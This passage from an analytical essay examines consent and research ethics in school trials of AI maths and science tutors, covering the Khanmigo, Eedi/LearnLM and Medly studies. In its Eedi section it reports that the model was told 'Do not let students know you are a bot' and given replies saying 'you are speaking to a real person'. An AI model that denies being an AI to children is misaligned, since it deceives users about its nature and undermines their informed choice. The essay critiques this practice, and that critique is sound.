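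A teacher's consent cannot replace the pupils' consent. Sungu and colleagues describe a "principal-agent problem", in which someone acting on another's behalf also has their own interests. A teacher who accepts a quick worksheet from the assistant saves an evening's work, but the pupils get a duller lesson. Children cannot avoid these worksheets, just as they could not avoid a tutor on the classroom screen, so families can realistically refuse only the surveys and the use of exam scores. Families should still be told about the trial, so that a parent who notices a change in the lessons knows whom to ask.

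The pupils' protection therefore depends mostly on the school, the ethics board and the teacher's freedom to stop using the tool. That freedom varies between trials. In one trial listed on the public registry ISRCTN, researchers asked science teachers in some schools to prepare lessons for 11- to 13-year-olds with ChatGPT, and teachers in the other schools to avoid generative AI. The Turkish teachers were only given access to the tool and could ignore it, though the emails put some pressure on them. A good teacher can protect a class by rejecting poor material. Sungu suspects that weaker teachers are more likely to use such material unchanged, so this safeguard may be least reliable for the pupils who were harmed.

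Kirschner argues that spreading generative AI through classrooms without good evidence is itself an unacceptable experiment on children. His criticism applies more to schools that adopt such tools without measuring their effects than to a trial with a control group. But it implies that a board should not approve a trial without careful review just because only adults use the AI.

A stopping rule based on average exam scores would have missed the harm in this trial. The researchers would have needed to decide in advance to test pupils partway through the term and check the results for lower-performing teachers' classes separately. Making up the lost learning would also be awkward, because offering extra lessons only to those classes would reveal which teachers the researchers had rated as weak. The school could avoid this by offering the lessons to every class in the departments that had the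 assistant, including many that did not need them.

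## The Tennessee trial of the Khanmigo tutor during required lessons

GPT Base harmed Turkish pupils' exam results because it gave away answers. Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy, responds with hints and questions instead. Middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, used it for two years in compulsory maths sessions. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) report on this trial, which they believe is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in public schools so far.

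The sessions lasted 25 to 40 minutes a day and were for small groups of pupils in grades 6 to 8 (roughly ages 11 to 14) who were behind in maths. In each of 18 schools, the researchers randomly chose whether one or two of the three year groups would practise on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, and then which ones. One school ran remedial maths in only two year groups, so the trial covered 53 year groups, 28 with the programme and 25 without. Those without it kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and maths software without an AI tutor. The same assignments applied in both school years, 2024–25 and 2025–26.

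The programme raised maths scores by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. This small gain is roughly what one would expect from earlier research on Khan Academy without AI. Most of the gain came in the second year, when pupils practised more.

Pupils did not use the tutor often. In the second year, 96 per cent of them sent it at least one message, but the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About one message in seven included a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low therefore credit the gain mainly to structured practice.

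### What the researchers disclose

The University of Toronto's ethics board approved the study on 23 April 2024 under number 46104, according to AEA RCT Registry's *AI-Powered Tutoring* (2024), the trial's entry in the American Economic Association's public register. Oreopoulos and Low mention a data-sharing agreement that Khan Academy coordinated for the platform's records. They do not give its terms, so parents cannot tell from the article how long anyone may keep the pupils' messages or what else the company may do with them.

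The researchers don't mention parental consent, the pupils' assent or a way to opt out in either place. Their sample counts are a small clue to whether any parents refused. For each term, they sort the remedial maths pupils missing from the analysis into three categories: missing test scores, finishing middle school and other permanent departures. They have no category for pupils whose parents refused. Perhaps nobody refused, or the researchers removed those pupils before counting. The board may also have waived consent, in which case parents may never have had a choice.

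American rules might not have required consent anyway. The trial compared ways of teaching remedial maths, which could fit the exemption for normal educational practices, and none of the funders that Oreopoulos and Low name is a US federal agency. However, Oreopoulos and Low do not say whether this was why. *Classroom effects of a preventive behavioral management program*, a report on a Swedish school trial, states that the researchers had a waiver of consent because they collected no personal or sensitive information, so readers can judge the reason for themselves.

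That reason would be hard to use for the Tennessee trial. The researchers had pupils' test scores, ethnicity, disability status and eligibility for subsidised meals, and they analysed 94,485 messages from 539 pupils. They used a language model to classify the messages that simple rules could not sort, but they do not name the model. When they published sample conversations, they paraphrased the pupils' words to keep the pupils anonymous.

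Pupils stayed in the study after they had caught up and left the remedial sessions, and by the last term these pupils made up 40 per cent of the sample. The researchers had a good reason to keep them: pupils left when their scores improved, so dropping them would have removed many of the programme's successes. But a letter home could easily have left this out, and a parent whose child had left the sessions would naturally assume that the study was over.

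The researchers also assigned the programme by year group, so a pupil could have Khanmigo in grade 6 and lose it in grade 7. A quarter of the second year's control group had been in the programme the year before. A parent who agreed to a year of AI tutoring had not necessarily agreed to have their child in the control group the next year.

### Refusing a lesson that the whole year group gets

A parent in Hamilton County might have objected to the random draw, to the tutor or to the use of the child's records. If the parent objected to the use of records, the researchers could easily have left the child out of the analysis. They made the draw before the first year began. Just over half of the pupils in the analysis joined after the first term, so the researchers could not have identified every family in advance to ask for consent.

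The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* allows researchers to seek consent after random assignment if they ask as soon as they have identified a participant, and before that person receives the intervention or provides data. In Tennessee this would have meant a new round of letters each term.

Refusing the tutor is harder, because the sessions are compulsory and a child cannot move to another year group to avoid it.

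How serious this problem is depends on how pupils receive the intervention. Nix and colleagues argue that the unit of intervention, not the unit of randomisation, matters for consent. They recommend identifying the participants, listing what the study exposes each of them to, and considering a waiver separately for each item. A new timetable affects the whole year group at once, but Khanmigo reached each pupil separately, through a chat window on their own screen.

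A child whose parents refused could probably have used one of the maths programs from the control sessions, in the same room and with the same teacher. This would have made more work for the teacher, but groups usually had only four to eight pupils. Many pupils ignored the tutor, but they were still part of the study, and their lack of interest became one of its main findings.

If randomising whole year groups were enough to justify a waiver of consent, researchers could choose that design just to avoid asking parents. The Ottawa Statement calls avoiding consent an inappropriate reason for cluster randomisation. Nothing suggests that this was the reason in Tennessee, where a teacher would have struggled to run two programmes in one small group.

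The design also requires more children than randomising pupils individually would. The researchers originally planned for 66 year groups of 50 pupils each and assumed an intracluster correlation of 0.1, meaning that about a tenth of the variation in scores lies between year groups. The standard formula divides the number of pupils by 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9, so the planned 3,300 pupils would have provided about as much information as 560 pupils randomised individually. The assumed correlation already partly accounts for pupils' earlier test scores.

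### Who is a participant and what a school may decide

The Ottawa Statement dates from 2012 and concerns health research, although its authors also expect ethics boards to review cluster trials in education. A person is a research participant if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The researchers intend the person to receive the experimental or control intervention.
- They directly target the person by manipulating his or her environment.
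- They interact with the person to collect data about him or her.
- They obtain identifiable private information about the person in order to collect data.

Pupils in the programme year groups meet the first condition whatever happens to their data. Pupils in the control year groups count too, because they may lose out by not getting the programme. This definition is broader than the American one, which also requires researchers to obtain information about the child. Removing the names from the Tennessee test scores and messages would have protected pupils' privacy, but they would still have been participants.

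A headteacher may decide whether the school joins a trial, after considering its staffing needs, its cost and whether teachers and pupils are likely to be willing. But the headteacher cannot consent on the pupils' behalf. According to *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, this is because members of a cluster can usually decide for themselves, and a gatekeeper does not know each person's interests and values well enough.

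The first reason does not apply to most twelve-year-olds. But children already have parents to decide for them. A headteacher is unlikely to know what several hundred families think about chatbots, and a district is even less likely to. Hamilton County Schools was also the researchers' partner in the trial, so it was poorly placed to speak for parents who had doubts.

Even if the Toronto board waived consent for the lessons because parents could not practically refuse them, the researchers could still have asked parents about the messages. When a board waives consent altogether, researchers can still inform families with a leaflet, but this does not count as consent.

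*Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* objects that the Ottawa recommendations fit badly when researchers evaluate a programme they did not start. If every school will get a programme but not all at once, there is little wrong with drawing lots for the order. This is a reasonable defence of some school trials, but not of the Tennessee trial, because the researchers set up the programme as an experiment and kept the same year groups out of it for two years.

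Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement*, reviewed 53 publications and found 24 gaps to consider in a forthcoming update of the Statement. The unresolved questions include when opt-out consent is acceptable, when researchers need a child's assent, and whether an intervention that people receive individually becomes a group intervention once an institution adopts it as policy. If it does, a district could make Khanmigo its policy for remedial maths and then argue that no family can refuse it.

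Goldstein and colleagues also found no guidance on when boards in both the researchers' country and the participants' country must review a trial. Critics raised this question about research in poorer countries, where the stakes are usually higher. But a board in Toronto may also know little about how schools in Tennessee normally deal with parents.

### When the company changes the tutor

For most of the trial, pupils opened Khanmigo by clicking an icon or a suggested request for help. On 29 January 2026, just as the last term of the trial was starting, Khan Academy made the tutor open by default shortly after the page loaded. The board's original approval was then 21 months old. Oreopoulos and Low report the change but don't say whether they told the board or the parents.

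The researchers found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to the tutor, or in how many messages they sent once they had started. Scores rose most in the last term, but the differences between terms could easily be due to chance.

These findings are reassuring, but nobody had them in January. The company presumably wanted pupils to use the tutor more. That was the stated aim of a broader redesign, which reached school districts after the trial's last term. A decision about whether to inform parents has to be based on what a change might do, because its effect is known only later.

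It also depends on what parents already know. If a letter had described a tutor that children could open when they wanted help, the January change would have made the letter inaccurate. A letter about "an AI tutor available during practice" would still have been true, though some parents might have imagined a less prominent tutor.

A sensible test is whether the change might lead a reasonable parent to reconsider consent. Correcting an exercise would not, but a parent might reconsider if the tutor began to give full answers, given the Turkish results, or if it began to record the child's voice or draw on earlier conversations. A new underlying model is harder to judge because the screen may look the same. Researchers would need to check that the tutor still withholds answers before pupils use it.

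Opening the tutor by default falls in between. As far as Oreopoulos and Low report, the company did not collect new kinds of data or relax the rule against giving answers, so asking every parent for consent again seems excessive. But pupils had previously chosen whether to open the chatbot, and now they had to ignore or close it if they didn't want it. The researchers could have sent a short notice at the start of term with a reminder of any right to withdraw, and that would have been enough.

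The ethics board should hear about more changes than parents do, because it can judge which ones parents need to know about. Boards usually expect researchers to get approval before changing a study. In this case the company made the change, and researchers can seek approval in advance only if they know about a change beforehand. Their agreement with the company could require advance notice of updates.

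The researchers' plans also changed. They wrote in their AEA RCT Registry entry that the programme would end in May 2025 and that they would then track results for a year, but the programme ran for a second year. They also planned lessons in English and hoped to survey pupils about their attitudes to school and life in general. Oreopoulos and Low report only on maths and mention no survey. The board may have approved these changes, but the public entry gives only the original approval date. Parents have more reason to expect a new letter about an extra year of AI tutoring than about a chat window that opens by itself.

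### The NUMI trial in the same district

Oreopoulos and his Toronto colleague Michael Liut planned another trial in Hamilton County, due to run from August 2026 to June 2027. AEA RCT Registry's *NUMI* (2026) gives a target of 1,500 to 2,100 pupils in grades 4 to 9. NUMI, a maths practice website designed for research, randomises individual pupils within each class.

The website's four versions differ in two ways. Pupils either have an AI tutor or see worked solutions when they make mistakes, and they either must solve three problems in a row before moving on or decide for themselves when they are ready. Comparing pupils in the same class should show what the tutor adds to ordinary practice software, which the Khanmigo trial could not show. However, pupils may share the tutor's hints with classmates, which could make the comparison less accurate.

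This design makes it easier to refuse the tutor. Classmates use different versions anyway, so the software could keep a child on a version without AI while the lesson goes on as planned. The researchers do not say in the public entry whether parents will have this choice. Refusing NUMI altogether would be harder, because the weekly assignment includes a short test that counts towards a participation grade.

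The need for a way to refuse is also greater. Each pupil changes version every trimester and never repeats one. Only two of the four versions lack the tutor, so every pupil will have it for at least one of the three trimesters. In the Khanmigo trial, some pupils in control year groups never had it. Rotation shares the possible benefits and risks more fairly, but it leaves a family that objects to chatbots no chance of being assigned to avoid the tutor throughout.

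Pupils may also find it harder to ignore future tutors. In an earlier one-class experiment in the district, Oreopoulos and colleagues varied whether pupils had to use an AI tutor after making a mistake. The AI help made pupils more accurate on the next question, though its effect on a short test a week later was small and uncertain. Many Khanmigo users could refuse informally by ignoring the tutor. If developers respond to low use by making tutors harder to avoid, pupils will need a formal right to refuse.

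The NUMI entry gives more detail about data than the Khanmigo entry does. The researchers state that no outside AI provider will store what pupils type, and that filters will suppress personal content. But in May 2026 the fields for the ethics board's name, approval date and approval number were blank. The team may have obtained approval later, since the trial was not due to start for more than two months. The Khanmigo team obtained approval before registering its trial.

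The researchers also plan to change the tutor during the year. They will give some pupils a version with humour and relatable examples, and they may add further tests before each trimester by updating the trial register. Few parents are likely to read it, so the first letter could tell them that the tutor's tone and the timing of its help will vary, but that the tutor will not reveal final answers.

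## The Eedi and Google DeepMind tutoring trials: what pupils were told

Pupils in Tennessee knew that Khanmigo was an AI. In a British trial in 2025, pupils chatted online with maths tutors, and an AI drafted the tutor's messages in about half of the chats. Oreopoulos and Low write that the tutor was "presented to the student as human". This describes the chats fairly, but it omits that pupils were told, when they agreed to take part, that their tutors might rely on AI support.

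### How the 2025 trial worked

Google ran the trial with Eedi, a British company whose maths platform the five participating secondary schools already used for an hour a week. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 over seven weeks. Eedi's questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. A pupil who got the first question in a unit wrong received help and then tried again.

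The researchers randomly assigned 91 pupils to pre-written hints and 74 to chats with a tutor. For each chat, the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini model adapted for teaching, to write the messages. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each LearnLM message before the pupil saw it. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, wrote their own messages in some chats and reviewed LearnLM's in others.

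Over 90 per cent of pupils corrected their mistake after an AI-drafted or human chat, compared with 65 per cent after a hint. On the first question of the next unit, the success rate was 66.2 per cent after AI-drafted chats and 60.7 per cent after human ones. The 95 per cent credible interval for that difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so the AI-drafted chats probably helped more, but they may not have.

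### What pupils, parents and schools knew

The researchers reported that every pupil gave informed consent. The notice about AI support was true but vague, and a 14-year-old could easily have pictured a tutor who sometimes looked things up with a chatbot rather than a model that wrote the first draft of every message. The screen looked the same in both kinds of chat.

The model's instructions gave it a tutor's name and included the line "Do not let students know you are a bot". The sample replies for rude pupils included a reminder that "you are speaking to a real person". Tutors could delete such a line, but the researchers do not report whether any pupil received it, or whether anyone asked if the tutor was an AI.

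They don't mention parental consent either, although British public funders expect it for children under 16. They also don't describe what the schools agreed to, so it is unclear whether a headteacher's agreement replaced parental consent. The pupil version of Eedi's *Privacy policy* (2024) mentions neither AI nor research, so it would have told pupils little. Families may have received a separate letter. The charity Action Tutoring has published one for its own research, *Privacy notice for pupils, parents and guardians* (2026), and says in the heading that the project involves AI tutoring.

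### How often tutors changed the drafts

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4 per cent of them unchanged and edited or rewrote the other 926. The widely quoted figure of 76.4 per cent also includes drafts in which the tutor changed only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. The researchers do not separate edits from complete replacements, so nobody outside the team can tell how many drafts the tutors replaced entirely.

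The most common reason tutors made a change, in 44.3 per cent of cases, was pacing. LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Tutors also made changes to clarify facts or context and to adjust the tone.

A review after the trial found no harmful content and five drafts with errors, all of which tutors had corrected. One contained a stray Chinese word for "triangle". But the review examined the messages that tutors had edited, so it would have missed mistakes in messages they approved unchanged. The supervising tutors also did much of the reviewing. The review is good evidence that tutors caught some errors, but these limits weaken it as evidence that they caught them all.

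### Whether the trial needed to hide the AI

People behave differently when they think they are talking to a machine. A pupil might try less hard, test the AI with silly questions or give up sooner. If pupils had known which chats were AI-drafted, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the messages' quality from the effect of pupils' feelings about AI.

Hiding the AI also reduced the risk of bias in the results. Pupils could cancel a chat and get a hint instead, and the researchers counted chats cancelled before the first message as hints. This method is fair only if pupils cancel AI chats and other chats equally often. If the AI chats had been labelled, pupils who disliked AI might have cancelled them, so the remaining pupils would have been keener and LearnLM would have looked better than it was. The researchers could have avoided this bias by keeping every cancelled chat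 in its randomly assigned group, but that would have diluted the measured effect.

Ethics boards usually accept deception only when the risk is low, no honest method would work, and participants learn the truth afterwards. BERA allows researchers to withhold information if the study design specifically requires it, but expects them to say so when they report the study. In *Human Participants in AI Research* (2023), Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind, who later co-led the Eedi trial, asks for a convincing justification for any deception and a debriefing as soon as data collection ends.

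The trial posed little risk to pupils. The chats were short and about maths, a teacher read every message, and a pupil could leave at any time. The main risk was probably a loss of trust, because a pupil who later discovered the arrangement might distrust the next online tutor, even if that tutor was human.

It does less well on necessity. The researchers needed to hide which chats were AI-drafted, but they did not need to be vague about how much the AI would write. They could have told pupils, "In some chats, an AI will write the messages and a teacher will check them. We will tell you which ones when the study ends." The children in the AI impostor game knew that some players were AI and still had to work out which. Adult peer reviewers had similar notice in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026). They knew that AI had generated a few of the submissions to a conference workshop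 but not which ones, and they could decline to review any that might be AI-generated.

Such a notice could have changed behaviour a little, since pupils might have spent the chats guessing whether the tutor was a bot. But it would have affected both of the kinds of chat that the researchers were comparing. The instruction to deny being a bot is harder to defend. If a pupil had asked, the tutor could have replied that a teacher checks everything and that pupils would be told the rest when the study ended.

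### Whether human approval makes the chat honest

The best argument for the researchers is that pupils were dealing with a person. Tutors had to revise each AI draft until they would be satisfied sending it themselves, and they took responsibility for it. Similarly, a headteacher who signs a letter drafted by a secretary has not deceived the parents. On this view, "you are speaking to a real person" was close enough to the truth, and the notice about AI support disclosed the AI's role.

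This argument works well for safety and accountability. A qualified adult read what the pupil wrote and could respond if something was wrong, which is more than most chatbots offer. The argument works less well on who was teaching. LearnLM wrote three-quarters of the messages in full, and one tutor said it asked good questions that she hadn't necessarily thought of. The researchers describe these pupils as "tutored by LearnLM" when reporting the results. Crediting the AI with the teaching in the article is awkward when it was instructed to pass as a human in the chat.

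Approval also means less as tutors get busier. In a small simulation after the trial, tutors handled an average of 3.5 chats at once with LearnLM's drafts and 2.3 without them. Handling more chats is part of the system's appeal, but it leaves tutors less time to think about each message. Eedi's *Five Things I Learned from Bibi Groot* describes the company as moving towards a system in which the AI would run by itself and a human would step in when a conversation went off track. Pupils in such a chat would not be speaking to a real person in any ordinary sense, so the defence would no longer apply.

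### Debriefing children

The researchers do not mention a debriefing. After the trial, they sent pupils a survey through the platform, and 27 replied. They could have debriefed pupils the same way, but a debriefing should not depend on whether a pupil opens a survey. A short debriefing in a maths lesson would reach nearly everyone.

The platform recorded the type of each chat, so it could have shown pupils which of their conversations LearnLM had drafted. The explanation should also make clear to children that they were not foolish to be taken in. Parents should get the same information at the same time, and families should be able to have the messages removed. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* shows this is workable. In that 2026 study, participants knew they would talk to a chatbot but not which conversational strategies it would use. The researchers revealed these in stages during an interview,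 then explained the whole design and let people withdraw their data or keep a copy.

The disclosure that BERA requires in published research lets other researchers judge the decision, but it is unlikely to inform the pupils, since few 14-year-olds will read an appendix containing the model's instructions.

### What a parent can agree to

If the researchers had told parents everything and asked them to keep it from their children, the parents could have judged whether the plan was safe. Parents often withhold things from children for good reasons, and this arrangement may be enough for a very young child, who could not follow an explanation of AI drafting anyway.

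Informing only the parents seems insufficient for pupils aged 13 to 15, because what a parent knows does not make the child's own decision better informed. A teenager who would have refused to chat with an AI has lost that choice, even if the parent read the form carefully.

Parents who know about the hidden AI may tell their children, so researchers who want to keep it secret have a reason to tell parents as little as they tell pupils. But parents who don't know about the deception have not agreed to it.

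It is reasonable to let parents agree to a delay in telling the child which chats involve AI, provided the child knows that something is being held back. Parents should not be able to authorise a false answer when the child sincerely asks.

### The 2026 trial

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* gives its size as 1,525 pupils in ten UK secondary schools over twelve weeks. The registry entry, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), had planned for about 1,200. Pupils in the four arms received one of the following:

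- static practice material and videos;
- AI-drafted tutoring based on the current question and the pupil's mistake;
- AI-drafted tutoring that also used the pupil's learning history;
- a human tutor working without AI.

| | 2025 trial | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Hints or tutoring for each pupil, then a new draw for each chat | One arm per pupil for the whole trial |
| Human check | Every AI message | Every AI message |
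| Personal details given to the AI | First name, year group and predicted score | Learning history in one arm; no name, age, gender or ethnicity |
| Main measure | Answers on Eedi's own platform | STAR Maths, another company's test |
| Public registration | None mentioned | Registered four days before tutoring began |
| Notice to pupils about AI | Tutors "might rely on AI support" | Not stated |
| Parental consent | Not mentioned | Not stated |

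Supervision therefore stayed the same, but the public documents do not show whether disclosure or consent improved. The researchers had less reason for secrecy under the new design. Their priority was to compare the two AI arms, and telling pupils in both that an AI was drafting the messages should have affected the two about equally. Secrecy would still have helped the comparison with human tutors, but pupils stayed in one arm for a whole term alongside classmates in other arms, so some could probably have worked out the difference anyway.

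The third arm raises a new consent question because the AI uses a pupil's past mistakes and responses to earlier tutoring, including some records that predate the trial. A family might accept an AI that uses today's wrong answer but not one that draws on a long record of what the child finds difficult. Withholding names and ethnicity is still sensible. Eedi withheld them partly because Stanford research had found that an AI tool gave Black students softer feedback when given their ethnicity.

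Eedi promised to publish the results at the start of the 2026–27 school year. None appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### A company that tests its own product

Eedi sells the platform, and one of its researchers leads the 2026 trial. Google owns LearnLM, the model used in 2025, and has since built its teaching abilities into Gemini. Both companies gain if the tutor works and would lose something if a frank letter led many families to refuse.

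The publicity reflects that interest. Eedi announced in a press release that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support, which is more definite than the interval justifies. Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* presented the trial alongside the news that LearnLM was now part of Gemini.

BERA tells researchers not to take on work in which commercial gain might compromise the validity of the research. A strict reading would rule out most company trials and deprive schools of useful evidence. Many education companies offer much less evidence than Eedi. Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, reports that a government-backed pilot found most firms' claims impossible to substantiate. Eedi had also let an outside team evaluate its platform in an earlier trial with 3,448 pupils, and it openly reports that the first six months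 showed no clear benefit.

Ethics review was less independent of the companies. Google DeepMind's own Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee approved both trials under the same number, 25/003. The shared number suggests the committee treated the second trial as an extension of the first, although the second had about nine times as many pupils and used more of their data. *Tailored to you* (2026), another Google DeepMind study, describes the committee as an internal board chaired by independent academics. Independent chairs help, but the company still runs the board. Under McKee's own guidelines, reviewers should have no conflicting interest in the outcome. A university board would be more independent, though not necessarily better informed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap?* finds most academic and corporate committees poorly equipped to review AI research.

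Registering the trial and using another firm's test make it harder for the companies to pick a flattering outcome, but the public entry hides the detailed design and contains nothing about what families were told. Researchers could fix this by attaching the consent letter and the model's instructions, or by releasing them after the trial if publishing them earlier would reveal too much to pupils.

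Eedi says an independent team is analysing the 2026 results. Outsiders can also run the whole evaluation, as in a trial of Eedi led by Sharad Goel of Harvard. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* says that trial is planned to include about 5,900 pupils in 2026–27. An outside evaluator has less reason to fear a low consent rate, but the company may still hold the pupils' chats. Eedi's privacy policy allows it to use de-identified data for research and commercial purposes, so a trial agreement would need to set a narrower limit on what happens to the chats after the trial.

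## The GCSE revision trials that used headteacher consent

The published accounts of the Turkish, Tennessee and Eedi trials do not mention parental consent. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) explain why they relied on headteachers' consent. Their paper, published in September 2026, covers small trials of Medly, an AI tutor, with pupils revising for GCSE science. GCSEs are the exams that most pupils in England take at 16.

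### Thirty-nine small trials

Medly commissioned and paid for the evaluation. The researchers work at WhatWorked Education, which runs a website where teachers can set up randomised trials in their own classes. EEF's *How micro-randomised control trials can generate rapid evidence on classroom practice* describes these "micro-RCTs" as quick evaluations that usually last several weeks or half a term and cost almost nothing to repeat. Harrison and colleagues favour them because AI products change quickly, and schools may be using a different version of the tutor by the time researchers publish a large trial.

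The pupils were in Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15). Each of the 39 teacher trials covered a topic the class had already studied, such as photosynthesis, electrolysis or atomic structure. After a 30-minute test, the website randomly assigned each pupil to Medly or to ordinary revision. The Medly pupils did one activity of about half an hour each week for four weeks. The AI marked their written answers against exam-board criteria and adjusted the difficulty. The control pupils spent the same time revising the topic with anything except Medly, and some used other revision websites.

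Of the 929 pupils who took the first test, 644 took the second. The Medly group scored 13.95 out of 35 and the control group 11.39, after adjustment for the first test. The difference was 0.33 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.48. The estimates were positive in all three subjects.

This is a large gain for about two hours of revision, and the researchers call the result preliminary. An AI marked the tests and the class teachers checked the marks, so the marking was not independent. More pupils missed the second test in the control group (33.2 per cent) than in the Medly group (27.7 per cent), which could have biased the comparison.

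### The case for asking only the headteacher

Harrison and colleagues argue that the activities matched routine teaching and carried little risk, that the evaluation records were anonymised, and that opt-in parental consent can bias a sample. The trials went through an internal ethics review and an independent academic review. The researchers relied on the public-interest basis in UK data protection law to use the data. They do not say whether anyone informed the parents or whether pupils could refuse.

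The trials were fairly close to routine. They replaced no teaching, and Medly found the schools among those already using its platform. But the researchers blocked the control pupils from Medly's material on the topic for the four weeks. A school that had chosen Medly would presumably have let everyone use it, so the trial may have denied half the pupils material they would otherwise have had. If the result is right, this lowered their scores by about two and a half marks out of 35. The harm was small because they had plenty of time to catch up before their GCSEs, but it came from the research rather than from ordinary school life.

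Letting pupils refuse would also have been easy, since about half of each class was revising without Medly anyway. The Ottawa Statement does not let a headteacher consent on pupils' behalf, even in trials that randomise whole groups, where refusal is harder to arrange.

Anonymising the evaluation records protects pupils' privacy from the researchers, but parents may be more concerned about Medly, the company whose platform pupils logged in to and typed their answers on. Harrison and colleagues do not explain what Medly may do with those answers.

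### Six surveys from 39 trials

Calling a trial low-risk is a prediction that has to be checked afterwards. The researchers invited the teachers to complete a survey about how the trial had gone, and received completed surveys for six of the 39 trials.

Of those six teachers, two had set Medly as homework and four had used it in lessons. Some reported trouble logging in, especially on mobile devices. Teachers' comments also suggested that some pupils were less willing than others to work through the reasoning rather than look for a quick answer. This matters because quick answers hurt learning in the Turkish trial.

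There is no such account of the other 33 trials. If something went wrong in four of the 39 classes, and the six surveys came from a random selection of teachers, there would be about a 50 per cent chance that none came from an affected class. If only one class had a problem, the chance would be 85 per cent. The real chances of missing a problem may be higher, since a teacher whose trial went badly may not want to fill in a survey about it.

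The test results could not have filled this gap for a single class. On average, about 24 pupils started each trial and 17 finished it. With 17 pupils, the confidence interval around a class's result extends about one standard deviation in each direction, so a teacher could not have detected a loss of about a fifth of a standard deviation, like the one in Turkey. Teachers may also misread the results. EEF's *WhatWorked Teachers* found that primary teachers who used the same website to test spelling lessons struggled to interpret effect sizes and confidence intervals. The EEF concluded that teachers need clear safeguards.

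Parents could also have given warnings, but only if they had known about the trial. This makes a letter home useful even when parents don't have to sign it.

### How many forms come back, and whose

The evidence for the researchers' third argument, about bias, is stronger. *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition* (Koning and van der Rijst, 2026) summarises two earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In one, covering 11 studies, response rates were 30 to 60 per cent with opt-in consent and 90 to 100 per cent with opt-out. In the other, covering 38 studies of mental health screening in schools, they were 55 to 58 per cent with opt-in and 90 to 96 per cent with opt-out. In *The Feasibility of a Novel School Peer-Led Mentoring Model*, a report on an exercise project for teenage girls in England, only 26 per cent of the opt-in forms came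 back in the first phase, so the project's researchers switched to opt-out with the approval of their ethics committee and the schools.

Pupils missing from opt-in studies also differ from the rest. *The Effects of Requiring Parental Consent for Research on Adolescents' Risk Behaviors* (Liu, Cox and colleagues, 2017), a meta-analysis that Harrison and colleagues cite in support of their approach, combined 15 studies with 104,074 children. Opt-in studies had lower response rates and included more girls, younger pupils and fewer African Americans. Pupils in opt-out studies reported more substance use, which suggests that opt-in studies missed some of the pupils the researchers most wanted to learn about.

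Koning and van der Rijst found a different pattern when a Dutch school switched from opt-out to opt-in consent partway through a study of alcohol use. Of the pupils aged 12 to 17 who took part under opt-out consent in 2019, 691 were due to still be at school a year later. Only 352 of them (50.9 per cent) took part again under opt-in consent in 2020. The pupils who dropped out were older and more often girls, and the researchers concluded that they were not a typical at-risk group. Some of the older pupils may have made the decision themselves, because those aged 16 and over did not need a parent's consent. The researchers also inferred consent from whether a pupil took part, so they could not tell whether the parent or the pupil had refused.

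Opt-in consent changed the sample in both studies, but girls were overrepresented in one and underrepresented in the other. Most of this research is about drinking, drugs or mental health. Parents who don't want their child questioned about alcohol may not object to science revision, so the response rate for an AI tutor trial could be higher, though some consent forms would still get lost.

### What the missing pupils do to the result

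Opt-in consent can distort a trial's result. Suppose half of a school's 200 pupils are high achievers, and 90 per cent of them return consent forms. The other half are low achievers, and only 50 per cent of them do. An AI tutor does nothing for the high achievers but raises the low achievers' scores by 0.20 standard deviations, so the true average gain is 0.10. The trial includes 90 high achievers and 50 low achievers, so it finds an average gain of 50 × 0.20 ÷ 140, or about 0.07. This underestimates the gain because too few of the pupils the tutor helps took part, and a school might therefore decide that the tutor isn't worth buying.

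Researchers can partly correct for this. If the school tells them how many pupils are in each group, without names, they can calculate the gain for each group separately and give both equal weight. This brings the estimate back to 0.10. The correction works only if the low achievers who returned their forms respond to the tutor like those who did not, and the estimate is less precise because it relies on fewer low achievers.

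The distortion also depends on how much more the tutor helps some pupils than others. In the Medly trials, the estimated gain was 0.28 standard deviations for disadvantaged pupils and 0.35 for the rest. If a quarter of pupils were disadvantaged and the return rates were again 50 and 90 per cent, opt-in would have changed the average gain by less than 0.01. The estimate for disadvantaged pupils is very uncertain, so the distortion could be larger, but the trials' results give little reason to think opt-in would have distorted them much.

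Losing pupils before random assignment is also less damaging than losing them afterwards. If parents refuse beforehand, the Medly and control groups remain comparable, although the result may not apply to every pupil. If pupils are lost after assignment, the groups may no longer be comparable. The Medly trials avoided losing pupils to parental refusal before assignment, but they lost 285 pupils after it.

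Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues (2013) argue in *Observational research with adolescents* that taking part in research can be a matter of justice, because young people benefit from knowledge about people like them. They would allow alternatives to signed parental permission in some low-risk studies. However, they are writing about surveys and similar research, where the main risks come from the questions and from who sees the answers, whereas a trial also changes what happens to the pupils.

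### What parents prefer

Researchers often debate opt-in and opt-out parental consent without asking parents. Van Woudenberg, Rozendaal and Buijzen (2023), in *Parents' perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research*, surveyed 156 parents in the Netherlands with children aged 8 to 16. The parents watched short videos about ten kinds of school research and rated how appropriate each procedure was for each kind, from 1 (not appropriate at all) to 7 (very appropriate). Opt-in consent averaged 5.31 and opt-out consent 4.10.

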